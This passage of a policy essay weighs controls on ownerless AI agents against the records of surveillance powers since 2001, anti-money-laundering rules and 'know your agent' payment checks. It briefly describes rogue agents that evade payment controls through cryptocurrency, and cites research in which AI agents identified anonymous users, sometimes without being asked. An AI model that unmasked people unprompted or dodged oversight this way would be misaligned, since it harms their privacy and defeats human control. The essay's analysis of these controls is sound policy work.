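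EFF's main objection to age checks also applies here. To keep out one group, a site has to check every visitor, so a rule meant for children also applies to adults. Millions of American adults have no valid government ID and could lose access. Others, such as survivors of abuse and undocumented migrants, have ID but also have good reasons not to link it to what they do online. Users cannot confirm that a site has deleted a copy of their passport, and companies that promised to delete such data have already had breaches.

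Software that estimates a visitor's age from their face doesn't require an identity document, but it makes more mistakes about people with darker skin, according to EFF. Visitors who fail the face check must then show a document. Agent detection could work the same way, with an automatic judgement first and an identity check for people it mistakes for agents.

EFF also warns about laws that supposedly don't require age checks but punish sites that show certain material to minors. A site can comply only by checking everyone or by removing the material for everyone. A law that punished platforms for hosting ownerless agents would create the same pressure to check everyone, even if it never mentioned identity.

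EFF campaigns against every such mandate, so its guide gives little weight to the benefits. The comparison is also imperfect, because sites usually apply an age limit on entry but could ask for proof of humanity only in high-stakes transactions, as Hadfield and colleagues propose.

### Naming the people behind the accounts

Pseudonyms have long protected people partly because unmasking them took a skilled investigator hours. Research suggests this protection is weakening. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names and links, and gave the summary to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and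 $4.

The agent also identified 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews about their work, though the researchers could not fully verify those matches. In a separate test, they started from LinkedIn pages and searched for the matching accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. Their method found 45% of the matching accounts, and 99% of its guesses were correct. An older technique for matching lists of attributes, adapted for the test, found 0.1%.

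These figures probably overstate the danger to careful people. Users who link their LinkedIn pages aren't hiding, and Lermen and colleagues say such users' profiles are easier to identify than most. People who write little are also harder to trace. When the researchers matched users across film forums at 90% precision, they identified 3% of those whose two sets of posts had one film in common and 48% of those whose posts had ten or more in common.

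Others have questioned this kind of evidence. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), which tests whether models can tell who wrote anonymous papers, criticises earlier studies for leaving obvious clues in the text and for not separating test samples from the models' training data. Lermen and colleagues removed direct identifiers but accept that models may have memorised some forum posts. They argue that memory alone would not explain why the results improved when a model had more time to reason.

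They also estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, a version of their attack would still find 9% of the matchable users at 90% precision, by making no guess in nearly every case. A cautious detector of rare targets could similarly avoid a flood of false alarms, but it would miss most of them.

The estimate is fragile, however, because the researchers tested only about 5,000 accounts that had no match. By their own formula, one wrong guess among those accounts would have cut the precision to about 4%, so the estimate must come from a setting at which the attack made no wrong guesses. Zero errors in 5,000 attempts is good evidence that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,700, but 90% precision requires a rate near one in a million when true matches are so rare.

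Despite these doubts, monitoring people has become much cheaper. At $1 to $4 per account, a government could try to name the owners of all million wrongly flagged accounts for $1 million to $4 million. Trying a billion accounts would cost $1 billion to $4 billion, which a large state could afford. Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could use the technique against dissidents, journalists and activists. They doubt that AI companies can block it, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching.

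It also weakens one of the safeguards that Chan and colleagues propose, giving investigators logs without names. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could identify some people from redacted records of their conversations with AI systems. In a test on film ratings that Netflix had published without names, agents identified 79% of the people even when they had the fewest clues, compared with 56% for an older method. Agents also sometimes linked records to individuals when nobody had asked them to. An agent that a platform assigned to look for bots might therefore also identify the platform's users.

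The same tools would be much less useful for finding ownerless agents. They match an account to a person's job, home town or old posts, and an ownerless agent has none of these. Failing to find a match proves little, since a careful human might not leave one either. Once an investigator has found a suspicious agent, the tools could help more by tracing the few accounts that paid for its first server or announced its release.

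## What anti-terrorism powers became after 2001

A government that built a monitoring or licensing system to deal with ownerless agents would still have it after the worry faded. Critics who expect the government to keep such a system, expand it or use it against people usually cite the powers that governments took, or began to use heavily, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Leaks, court rulings and inspectors have made public much of the 25-year record of those powers.

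Critics make two complaints about that record. The first is function creep, the use of a power or dataset for purposes other than the one that justified it. The second is the ratchet effect, the claim that state powers grow in a crisis and do not shrink back to their former size. Either can happen without the other. Police might search a terrorism database for burglars without adding any names to it, or double its size while still listing only terrorism suspects. Limits on use are a remedy for function creep, while expiry dates, known as sunset clauses, are a remedy for the ratchet effect.

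### Higgs's ratchet and the case against it

The economist Robert Higgs set out the ratchet thesis in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how the US government grew through two world wars and the Depression. In his account, a government takes on new powers in a crisis, gives up only some of them afterwards, and ends up with more power than it would have had without the crisis. By then agencies and their clients have a stake in the powers, courts have upheld them and the public has got used to them. The thesis is hard to test because nobody can observe how government would have developed without the crisis.

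In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject the thesis that security powers outlast emergencies. They argue that its supporters don't explain why voters, legislators and courts would fail to withdraw the powers afterwards. The suspension of habeas corpus (the right to challenge one's detention in court) during the Civil War ended, as did the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and powers that persist may do so because they work.

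Their argument depends on outsiders being able to see a power well enough to judge it, and on the useful powers being the ones that survive. Two American surveillance powers provide evidence on both points.

### Phone records under section 215

The Patriot Act of October 2001 required banks to check their customers more closely and expanded the government's surveillance powers. Section 215 let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to order a business to hand over "any tangible things" for a terrorism or spying investigation. The court meets in secret and usually hears only from the government.

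The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, was by then collecting Americans' phone records in bulk on the president's authority alone. In 2006 the court moved the programme under section 215. Congress had just required that the records be "relevant" to an investigation, and the court accepted the government's argument that nearly every call record in the country was relevant because analysts needed them all to find the few that mattered. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The statute was public, but very few people knew of this interpretation.

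The public learned of the collection in June 2013, when the *Guardian* published a court order leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews national security programmes, found the collection illegal, as PolicyRisk's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* notes. The vote was three to two.

The board had seen the classified files, and it could not identify one threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In about seven years the programme had arguably identified one unknown suspect, who was sending money to a Somali militant group, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. This is the result to expect from the base-rate calculation for ownerless agents when nearly all the records belong to innocent people.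 A dissenting member objected that past plots are too narrow a test, since the programme might prove useful in a future attack.

In June 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request only those of specific suspects and their contacts. Even so, it received more than 500 million records in 2017, counting duplicates, from about 40 targets. In 2018 it deleted three years of records because companies had sent data it had no right to receive, and it soon stopped the programme. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported in 2020 that this narrower version had cost $100 million and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have. Section 215 lapsed that March, and the law went back to a narrower version from before the Patriot Act, except for investigations already open.

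Bulk collection is poor evidence for a strict ratchet, because the power returned to roughly its former size and the programme remained focused on counterterrorism. But it lasted 14 years and ended only after a leak. The correction that Posner and Vermeule expect could not begin while voters and most legislators did not know about the programme.

### How section 702 works and what it is for

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also began as a secret programme after 2001. Newspapers exposed the programme in 2005, and Congress passed a temporary law in 2007, then section 702 in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

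Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the surveillance court their procedures for choosing targets and searching the collected messages. The court approves the procedures, not the individual targets, who must be foreigners outside the United States. Agencies then order American communications companies to hand over the targets' messages. When a target and an American write to each other, the American's messages go into the same database as the target's, and the FBI can search it for that American by name without a warrant.

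The government counted about 89,000 surveillance targets under Section 702 in 2013. By 2025 the count was 349,823, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026) quotes a complaint from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, that agencies have extended a temporary counterterrorism power to narcotics, cybersecurity and domestic surveillance.

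That complaint is only partly right about the law. The definition of foreign intelligence already covered spying, weapons proliferation and foreign affairs, so using section 702 against a foreign government's hackers needed no new authority. Drugs are a better example, because Congress added them to the definition in 2024, though openly and by vote.

The clearest case of these powers being used beyond their original purpose was the FBI's searches of messages that agencies had collected while monitoring foreign targets. The FBI made more than 278,000 improper searches, according to a surveillance court opinion of April 2022 cited in Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*. They included searches for people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. Many of these breaches came from misapplying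 the rule that a search must be likely to find foreign intelligence, rather than from a plan to spy on opponents.

In 2014 the oversight board unanimously judged the programme "a relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent", because agencies may not target Americans. That rule did limit collection, but it didn't prevent agencies from searching for protesters in what they had already collected.

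### The 2024 renewal

Congress renewed section 702 for two years in April 2024, tightening some parts and widening others. It added drugs to the law's scope and extended the duty to cooperate to nearly any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. That wording could cover a data centre that only rents out servers. The government told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) that it has applied the wider duty narrowly, according to the board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026).

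Congress also required a lawyer or supervisor to approve most FBI searches for Americans in advance, and the FBI's deputy director to approve searches for politicians and journalists. It did not require a warrant. A House amendment to add that requirement failed 212–212, according to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026).

| Year | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
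| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The steep fall began before the new law, so the law cannot explain all of it. The FBI had already tightened its own rules after the court's criticism. Searches using sensitive terms, such as the names of politicians, journalists and religious groups, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025.

The counts may also be too low. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that in March 2026 the surveillance court objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records required by the 2024 law. If the FBI did not log its uses of these filters as searches, they are missing from the table. The government had to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September, but had done neither by late October. The Justice Department's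 inspector general thought widespread improper searching had apparently stopped, but would not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past".

### What expiry dates have achieved

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. House Republicans could not agree on a long renewal, so Congress extended it twice, by ten days and by 45 days. On 11 June the House rejected a third extension by 198 votes to 218. Most Democrats refused to renew the law while Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, was acting director of national intelligence. Locke Step reports that 19 Republicans voted no because the bill had no warrant requirement. Section 702 expired on 12 June.

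Collection under Section 702 continued after the law lapsed. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps existing orders in force until they expire. The surveillance court had approved another year of surveillance in March, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, the new director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Two senior Republican senators had asked for a draft executive order in case the agencies needed another legal basis.

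The intelligence agencies want Congress to renew the law before new members arrive in January, possibly as part of the annual defence bill. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that privacy advocates in Congress oppose renewing it this session without major reforms.

| Expiry date | Power | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2005 | 16 Patriot Act provisions | After short extensions, Congress made 14 permanent and gave section 215 a new date |
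| February 2008 | The temporary 2007 law | Lapsed, and section 702 replaced it in July |
| 2009 to 2011 | Section 215 | Congress extended it repeatedly without reform |
| End of 2012 | Section 702 | Congress renewed it for five years |
| June 2015 | Section 215 | Lapsed briefly, then Congress renewed it without bulk collection |
| End of 2017 | Section 702 | Congress renewed it for six years with modest limits on searches |
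| End of 2023 | Section 702 | Congress extended it in the defence bill, then renewed it for two years with larger changes |
| March 2020 | Section 215 | Lapsed, and Congress has not restored it |
| April 2026 | Section 702 | Lapsed in June after two extensions, but collection continues |

Only the 2020 lapse has so far ended a power without a replacement. Expiry dates were better at forcing changes than at ending powers, because a minority in Congress can demand something in return for renewal. They worked best once the public knew how the power was being used. Congress extended section 215 without reform while the interpretation that allowed bulk collection was secret, then ended the practice at the first expiry date after Snowden's leak.

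The strongest evidence for Higgs's argument is Congress's decision to make 14 provisions permanent, which meant it no longer had to vote to renew them. Most emergency powers attract less attention than section 215.

### The oversight board since 2025

The board that assessed both programmes normally has five members and needs three to conduct oversight business. In early 2025 President Trump pressed its three Democrats to resign and removed them, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. Two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued.

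A district court ordered the reinstatement of the two Democrats whom Trump had fired from the privacy board, but an appeals court suspended that order (MLex, *US appeals court denies en banc rehearing of stay on PCLOB firings*, 2025). The case then waited for the Supreme Court, which in June 2026 gave presidents unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. In November the two were still arguing that Congress had meant to keep this board independent (Mathur-Ashton, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, 2026). The Supreme Court's ruling makes their chances look poor.

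The board's staff still published a report on section 702 in April 2026. A full board had approved the project in 2024, but no quorum voted on the report's conclusions. The staff found the programme highly valuable and warned that the FBI might now be searching its data for Americans too rarely. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes critics who dismissed the report as the work of one member.

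The report contains useful evidence, including that 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 drew on section 702. That figure measures how much agencies rely on the programme. The board set a harder test for phone records in 2014, when it looked for cases in which the records had changed the outcome. The staff also cite threats that searches for Americans helped to avert, but the public cannot check these claims without the details. Many critics of section 702 accept that collecting foreigners' messages is useful and object only to the searches for Americans.

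### Stop and search in Britain

Section 44 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 let police stop and search people without suspicion, to look for articles that terrorists could use. A senior officer had to designate the area, for no more than 28 days at a time. In London the police renewed the designation without a break from February 2001, so the power applied across the whole city for years.

Police used the stop-and-search power in 2003 on Kevin Gillan, who was on his way to protest at an arms fair, and on Pennie Quinton, a journalist who had come to film the protest. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in January 2010 that the power was too broad and had too few safeguards against abuse. Home Office figures for the year to March 2010 record 101,248 searches under the power in Great Britain, none of which led to an arrest for terrorism. Supporters argued that the searches deterred attacks,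 an effect that arrest figures cannot measure.

The government stopped searches without suspicion in July 2010, and Parliament later required a senior officer to reasonably suspect an imminent act of terrorism before designating an area for such searches. Police in Great Britain did not use the new power until September 2017, after a bomb on a London train. Searching protesters was a clear case of function creep, but the power was cut back almost to nothing after nine years and a ruling from a court that the government did not control.

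### Which thesis the cases support

The US phone records programme and British stop and search powers were both cut back, which counts against the strong ratchet thesis that powers do not shrink. Both cases also count against the idea that officials will give up a power because it isn't working. The phone records programme produced almost nothing for 14 years, and the US government was still defending it when Snowden leaked a court order for the records.

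Section 702 partly supports each side. Its growth fits Higgs's argument, but it also fits Posner and Vermeule's explanation that the programme lasted because it was useful. Congress and the FBI sharply cut improper searches without ending the programme, which suggests that much of the searching was never necessary. Function creep is the better documented danger in this record, and expiry dates alone did little to stop it.

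### What carries over to AI

The closest parallel is with monitoring AI agents, because their logs are also largely records of the people they work for. A law could forbid officials to target humans, as section 702 forbids them to target Americans, and still let them search the logs for a particular person afterwards. The experiments on identifying the people behind anonymous accounts suggest that finding a protester in such logs would also be easier now.

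A licensing rule is more open to the kind of reinterpretation that happened to section 215, where "relevant" came to cover records of every call in the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security has already given "for an entity" a contested meaning in its chip rules. An expiry date would help less if permits, orders or chip locks outlasted the law that created them, as the surveillance court's orders did in 2026.

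Several differences weaken the analogy. Chips are physical goods, and a licence to rent 758 of them creates a list of large customers, which is much less revealing than a database of private messages. The main danger in licensing is that an official could refuse a licence to a rival or critic, and the record on surveillance is little evidence of how often that would happen.

Secrecy is another difference. The chip rule is public, lawyers dispute its wording in print, and the companies it binds can afford to sue, so a secret interpretation would be harder to sustain for years. Monitoring for rogue agents would probably be more secret, because officials would not want agents or their creators to learn how they are detected. The post-2001 record is therefore a stronger warning against monitoring than against licensing.

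The danger from AI may also grow in a way that the danger from terrorism did not. If models keep improving, an authority that is adequate one year may be too weak a few years later, and expanding it, for example by lowering a compute threshold, could be a reasonable response rather than a ratchet. But a real ratchet would then be harder to recognise, because officials could justify each expansion by pointing to the latest model. Someone would have to check whether the last expansion had worked, as the oversight board did for phone records when it still had a quorum.

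## What anti-money-laundering rules cost and achieved

Agent registries and compute licences would rely on private companies to check their customers. Banks have done this for governments for half a century under laws against money laundering, which is disguising criminal income so that its owner can spend it safely.

A bank has to establish who each customer is, watch what passes through the account, and report anything suspicious to a government agency. If it misses something, regulators can fine it and prosecutors can charge it. Suppose a florist who usually deposits €2,000 a week receives €50,000 from abroad. The bank's software raises an alert, an employee reviews it, and the bank may file a report. In most countries the law forbids the bank to tell her about the report. *What Suspicious Transaction Reports Actually Capture* (Aziani and Nazzari, 2023) describes firms with these duties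 as gatekeepers, and *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences* (Levi, 2020) calls them "unpaid agents of the state".

### From the Bank Secrecy Act to the Patriot Act

In the United States the model began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which required banks to keep records of their customers' transactions and report large cash ones. The Treasury set the reporting threshold at $10,000 and has never raised it. Inflation has since cut its value by more than 85%, so the rule now covers much smaller transactions in real terms, although nobody voted to extend it.

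The Supreme Court removed the main constitutional obstacle in *United States v. Miller* (1976). Federal agents suspected Mitch Miller of running an illegal whiskey still and obtained his bank records without a warrant. The Court held that Miller had no constitutional privacy interest in the records, because they belonged to his banks and he had chosen to share the information with them. In 1978, Congress passed a law that gave bank customers some protection, but it exempted the reports that banks must file.

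Money laundering became a US federal crime in 1986. In 1989 the G7 governments founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which issued its first 40 recommendations in April 1990, according to RUSI's *Deep Impact?*. FATF members inspect one another's laws and can put a country that does badly on a "grey list", which makes foreign banks wary of it. The early international rules covered only drug money. Levi recalls that China and Russia still wanted that limit in 1994, but the rules now cover all crimes, including overseas tax evasion and terrorist financing.

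The Patriot Act of 2001 led to rules that require American banks to collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account. Unlike section 215, these rules needed no renewal. Governments have also extended the duties to other trades, including, according to Levi, accountants, lawyers, notaries, estate agents and car dealers. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) points out that the United States, which pressed other countries to adopt the system, has left gaps for its own lawyers and estate agents.

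### What happens to the reports

American firms filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 13,000 a day, and 21.5 million reports of cash transactions. These figures come from the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) by FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports.

Investigators seem to follow up only a small share of suspicious-activity reports. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, reported on a survey of 19 institutions. At the median bank, about 4% of reports led to an inquiry from law enforcement. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that European authorities investigated about 10% of reports further. The American figure is probably too low, because an investigator can read a report in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank.

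FinCEN emphasises use of the whole database, which government users searched 63.9 million times in 2025, but the number of searches does not show how often they found something useful. Only 11.7% of investigations by the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, began with a filing. The main subject appeared in at least one filing in 88.6% of the cases they opened, but that is weak evidence by itself that the filings helped, because anyone who deposits more than $10,000 in cash appears in the database.

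FinCEN also links reports to active investigations in five FBI programmes, with shares ranging from 15% for international terrorism to 48% for organised crime and drugs. About 20,000 suspicious-activity reports name subjects in those programmes, equal to 0.4% of a year's filings. Other agencies use the database too, so the share of reports that are useful is higher, but the great majority probably describe people whom nobody ever investigates.

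Banks file so many reports partly because they risk a large fine for failing to report a launderer, while an unnecessary report costs them little. The economist Előd Takáts showed in a 2011 model that heavy fines can make reports less useful, because banks "cry wolf" by filing so many that the important ones are hard to pick out.

Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, tested whether more reports help. They compared reports filed in EU countries between 2006 and 2014 with money-laundering convictions over the following three years, using a model of the form

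$$\log(\text{convictions}) = a + b\,\log(\text{reports})$$

The first estimate of $b$ was between 0 and 1, which would mean that doubling the reports raises convictions but less than doubles them. This held after controlling for fixed differences between countries, such as their laws. But reports and convictions had both been rising over time, and after accounting for that trend, the relationship within countries was no longer statistically significant.

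The data are old, and some countries did not supply figures for every year, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Counting money-laundering convictions also leaves out cases in which a report helped police catch a drug dealer who was charged only with selling drugs. The study is good evidence against judging a country by how many reports it files, but weaker evidence that the reports are useless.

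### How much criminal money the authorities take

Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) makes the best-known case that the anti-money-laundering system fails. Pol concluded that it affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs over a hundred times what it recovers. His rounded inputs, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), were $3 billion recovered each year, $3 trillion in criminal funds, and $300 billion in compliance costs.

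$$\frac{3\text{ billion}}{3\text{ trillion}} = 0.1\% \qquad\qquad \frac{300\text{ billion}}{3\text{ billion}} = 100$$

Other estimates are higher but still small.

| Estimate | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| UN Office on Drugs and Crime, 2011 | Laundered money that authorities seize or freeze, worldwide | Probably about 0.2% |
| Europol, 2016 | Criminal profits that authorities finally confiscate, in the EU | 1.1% |
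| Pol, 2020 | Criminal funds that authorities recover, worldwide | About 0.1% |

All of these depend on guesses about the total. Pol says the data are poorly validated and his findings cannot be definitive. Public Accountant's *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?* traces the usual estimate, that launderers handle 2% to 5% of world GDP, to a 1998 IMF figure, and puts compliance costs at more than $200 billion a year. Levi calls such global figures "facts by repetition".

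Better data would probably still show a very low seizure rate. If criminal funds were only a third of Pol's figure, authorities would still recover just 0.3% of them. If compliance cost $200 billion instead of $300 billion, the system would still cost 67 times what it recovers. The more serious objection is that Pol's cost ratio counts only recovered money as a benefit, when governments wanted to reduce crime.

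### What seizures leave out

*AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023), a post on the blog Moneyness, defends anti-money-laundering rules with evidence from smugglers' own accounts. Dutch police broke up six operations between 2003 and 2011 that carried drug money to Colombia, typically €300,000 at a time in €500 notes hidden in suitcases. The fees for changing small notes into large ones, the couriers, the flights and the brokers' profit together cost 10–15% of the money's value, compared with about 0.5% for a wire transfer. The difference is roughly €30,000 to €45,000 per suitcase, none of which would be counted as a seizure.

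Such a cost could make some crimes not worth committing. If a tenth of Pol's $3 trillion bore an extra cost of 10%, criminals would pay $30 billion, ten times what the authorities recover. But as one of the blog's readers objects, most of that money would go to other criminals, so it can't simply count as a public gain. The gain depends on how many crimes the extra cost prevents, which nobody has measured. Six police cases are not enough to establish how many traffickers avoided banks, and the study that the blog draws on describes its explanation for the smuggling as speculative.

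The main recent review, Nazzari and Reuter's *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (2025), found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. This fits the Dutch figures if the early rules raised the price of laundering and the later expansions added little. The review also found evidence that the system helps the police. According to Global Anticorruption Blog, reports frequently support American investigations of drug traffickers and human smugglers by adding details or corroborating other evidence.

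Researchers also disagree about why the system performs badly. Nazzari and Reuter blame its execution, saying that governments left out important parts, regulators were lax, and major banks repeatedly broke the rules. Pol calls blaming banks a "convenient fiction" and thinks the design is at fault. For anyone copying the design, better execution would fix only the faults that Nazzari and Reuter describe.

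The banks' record suggests that the two explanations overlap. Banks earn money from the customers they are supposed to police. Regulators fined financial institutions $36 billion between 2008 and 2019, by Levi's count, yet large violations continued. TD Bank's anti-money-laundering programme had looked adequate on paper, but in October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to a money-laundering conspiracy after leaving $18.3 trillion of transactions unmonitored over ten years, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026).

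### Closed accounts

While some banks ignored real launderers, others dropped customers who had done nothing wrong. Banks call this "de-risking", and it follows from the incentives. Let $m$ be what an account earns the bank in a year, $k$ the cost of checking it, $p$ the chance that it leads to a penalty and $F$ the size of the penalty. The bank does better to close the account when

$$m < k + pF$$

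Suppose an account earns a bank €150 a year, costs €40 to check, and has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a €20 million fine. The expected fine is €200, so the bank expects to lose €90 a year by keeping the customer, even though the customer is almost certainly honest. The calculation doesn't include the customer's losses. Closing a whole class of accounts, such as those of money-transfer shops, also saves the bank from examining each one.

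British banks closed 343,000 accounts in 2021/22, up from 45,000 in 2017, when new money-laundering regulations took effect. The Center for Freedom and Prosperity, which campaigns against these rules, cites these figures from a study for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank. The figures do not show how many closures the regulations caused, since banks also close accounts for fraud or inactivity.

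Maryland Today's *Banks’ Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist* describes a retired woman named Alida, who learned at a grocery till that her bank was closing her account because of a suspicious $10,000 deposit. She could not receive her social security payments, and no other bank in Maryland would accept her. A lawyer established that she was a victim of identity theft, but it took 16 months to clear her name, and the bank never explained its actions.

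Whole countries can lose access in the same way. Banks have cut ties with institutions in poor countries that cannot meet FATF's standards, and South Sudan has had trouble securing international finance as a result, according to Global Anticorruption Blog.

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed to penalise banks only for serious or systemic failures and to let them spend more effort on high-risk customers. If banks believed it, the change would lower $p$ for ordinary accounts. In the example, halving the expected fine would cut the bank's costs to €140 and make the account worth keeping. But a bank inclined to overlook a profitable launderer would also have less to fear.

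### Terrorist-financing rules and civil society

In October 2001 FATF told governments to review their laws on non-profit organisations, which it said were particularly vulnerable to abuse by terrorists. Governments that wanted to restrain their critics could then cite an international standard as justification.

In December 2020, a month before a general election, Uganda's financial intelligence authority had banks freeze the accounts of the Uganda National NGO Forum and the Uganda Women's Network over alleged terrorist financing. It lifted the freeze after the vote. In Nigeria, the central bank persuaded a court in November 2020 to freeze 20 accounts connected with protests against police brutality, again alleging links to terrorism. The court lifted the freeze three months later. In December 2020, Turkey passed a law that it presented as a measure against the financing of weapons of mass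 destruction. The law also allowed the interior ministry to suspend associations' board members if they were on trial for terrorism offences, which Turkish prosecutors interpret broadly.

In these cases, FATF's standards meant that banks had already identified their account holders and that a freeze took effect before anyone had to prove the allegation. The standards did not necessarily cause the repression, because all three governments had other ways to put pressure on activists. FATF dropped the phrase "particularly vulnerable" in 2016 and in 2023 told countries to limit their measures to organisations at real risk. These changes help a non-profit challenge an excessive law, but they cannot make up for losing access to money during an election campaign.

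### Know your agent

Financial firms are discussing "know your agent" checks, which would extend customer checks to AI agents. According to PYMNTS's *The KYA Moment*, these checks establish which agent is acting, who authorised it and within what limits. An American Banker opinion piece, *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance*, suggests that existing anti-money-laundering duties might already require banks to link every agent to a verified customer.

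An IMF note urges regulators to require verifiable identities for financial bots and to tie them to legal entities, according to PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent*. The note proposes three separate layers, in which the agent plans an action, fixed rules check whether it is allowed, and existing payment systems move the money. If a florist's agent wants to spend €400 on tulips, the rules check the order against its €500 weekly limit. That limit would stop a hijacked agent from emptying the account, though the agent could still waste €500.

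Incode's *What the IMF Got Right About Know Your Agent* objects that the standards the IMF note endorses verify the agent and its mandate but not the human behind them. Incode sells identity checks, so it has an interest in the objection, but any such scheme is vulnerable to stolen credentials and paid stand-ins.

Hadfield and colleagues want payment controls for a further purpose, to keep agents from accumulating wealth faster than regulators can respond. They suggest limiting the kinds of transactions agents may make and setting procedures for freezing rogue agents' accounts. They reject economy-wide customer checks as onerous and hard to apply evenly.

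### Which parts would work for agents

Payment controls are better suited to stopping ownerless agents than terrorists in one respect. A terrorist attack may need little money and happen only once, but an ownerless agent has to pay for servers for as long as it runs. Extra costs also do more damage to a business with thin margins. If hiding its payments cost an agent 10–15% of its revenue, the usual rate for the Dutch smugglers, an agent that earned 20% more than it spent would just survive, but one that earned 10% more would fail. However, agents could use digital currencies, which may be much cheaper than carrying banknotes to Colombia.

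"Know your agent" checks are also easier to carry out. A bank has to guess whether the florist's €50,000 came from crime, while a payment system can check whether she signed a mandate and whether an order falls within it. The system can reject an unauthorised order at once, without involving an official or reporting to the government. This removes much of the reason for over-reporting, as long as legislators don't add a duty to report suspicious agents.

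Such a duty would bring back the incentives that lead banks to close accounts. Agents work around the clock and retry failed payments many times, and PYMNTS notes that fraud software expects attacks to look like this. A bank that faced a large fine for serving one ownerless agent might drop customers who use agents heavily. Cloud providers that had to vet their customers could likewise drop small users. A rule could reduce the harm by requiring the bank to block the agent but leave its owner's account open, and by giving the owner a reason and a quick appeal, neither of which Alida had.

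FATF itself observed in 2006 that criminals move to other methods when governments act against one (quoted in Colella, Maskus and Peri, 2024). Ownerless agents would also switch methods, probably to cryptocurrency. Governments can punish crypto exchanges, as when Binance paid $4.3 billion for breaking anti-money-laundering rules, but an agent that finds a server host willing to accept cryptocurrency directly doesn't need an exchange.

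Governments could also decide what success would mean, which they never did for anti-money-laundering policy. For *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, Ferwerda (2018) asked European officials and prosecutors what the policy was for, and their answers ranged from reducing crime to complying with FATF's recommendations. According to The Regulatory Review, the US Government Accountability Office found that American agencies still lack a shared goal and do not collect the information needed to judge their efforts.

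A scheme for agents is easier to test because its purpose is narrower. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested identity checks in company registration by posing as consultants and emailing thousands of firms around the world that set up companies. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. Regulators could similarly send test agents with no valid owner to banks and cloud providers and count how many obtain an account. They could also send properly authorised agents and count how many the same firms turn away.

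## Controls that weigh more on the law-abiding

Sending ownerless and authorised test agents to banks and cloud providers would show how often ownerless agents get accounts and authorised agents don't. A control that often makes both errors burdens honest people and barely hinders anyone else.

Every rule burdens someone, so the existence of a burden is a weak objection to a control. A speed limit delays careful drivers, but it slows reckless ones too. The unequal-burden objection applies only to controls that burden compliant people heavily and illicit actors lightly. Whether a control does this depends mostly on how easily illicit actors can get around it.

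### When evading costs less than obeying

Let $c$ be what a rule costs each compliant operator, and $e$ what an illicit operator pays for the cheapest way around it. The rule is perverse when $c$ is large enough to matter and

$$e < c$$

A rule with $e$ far above $c$ may still be a waste of money, but it does not favour those who break it.

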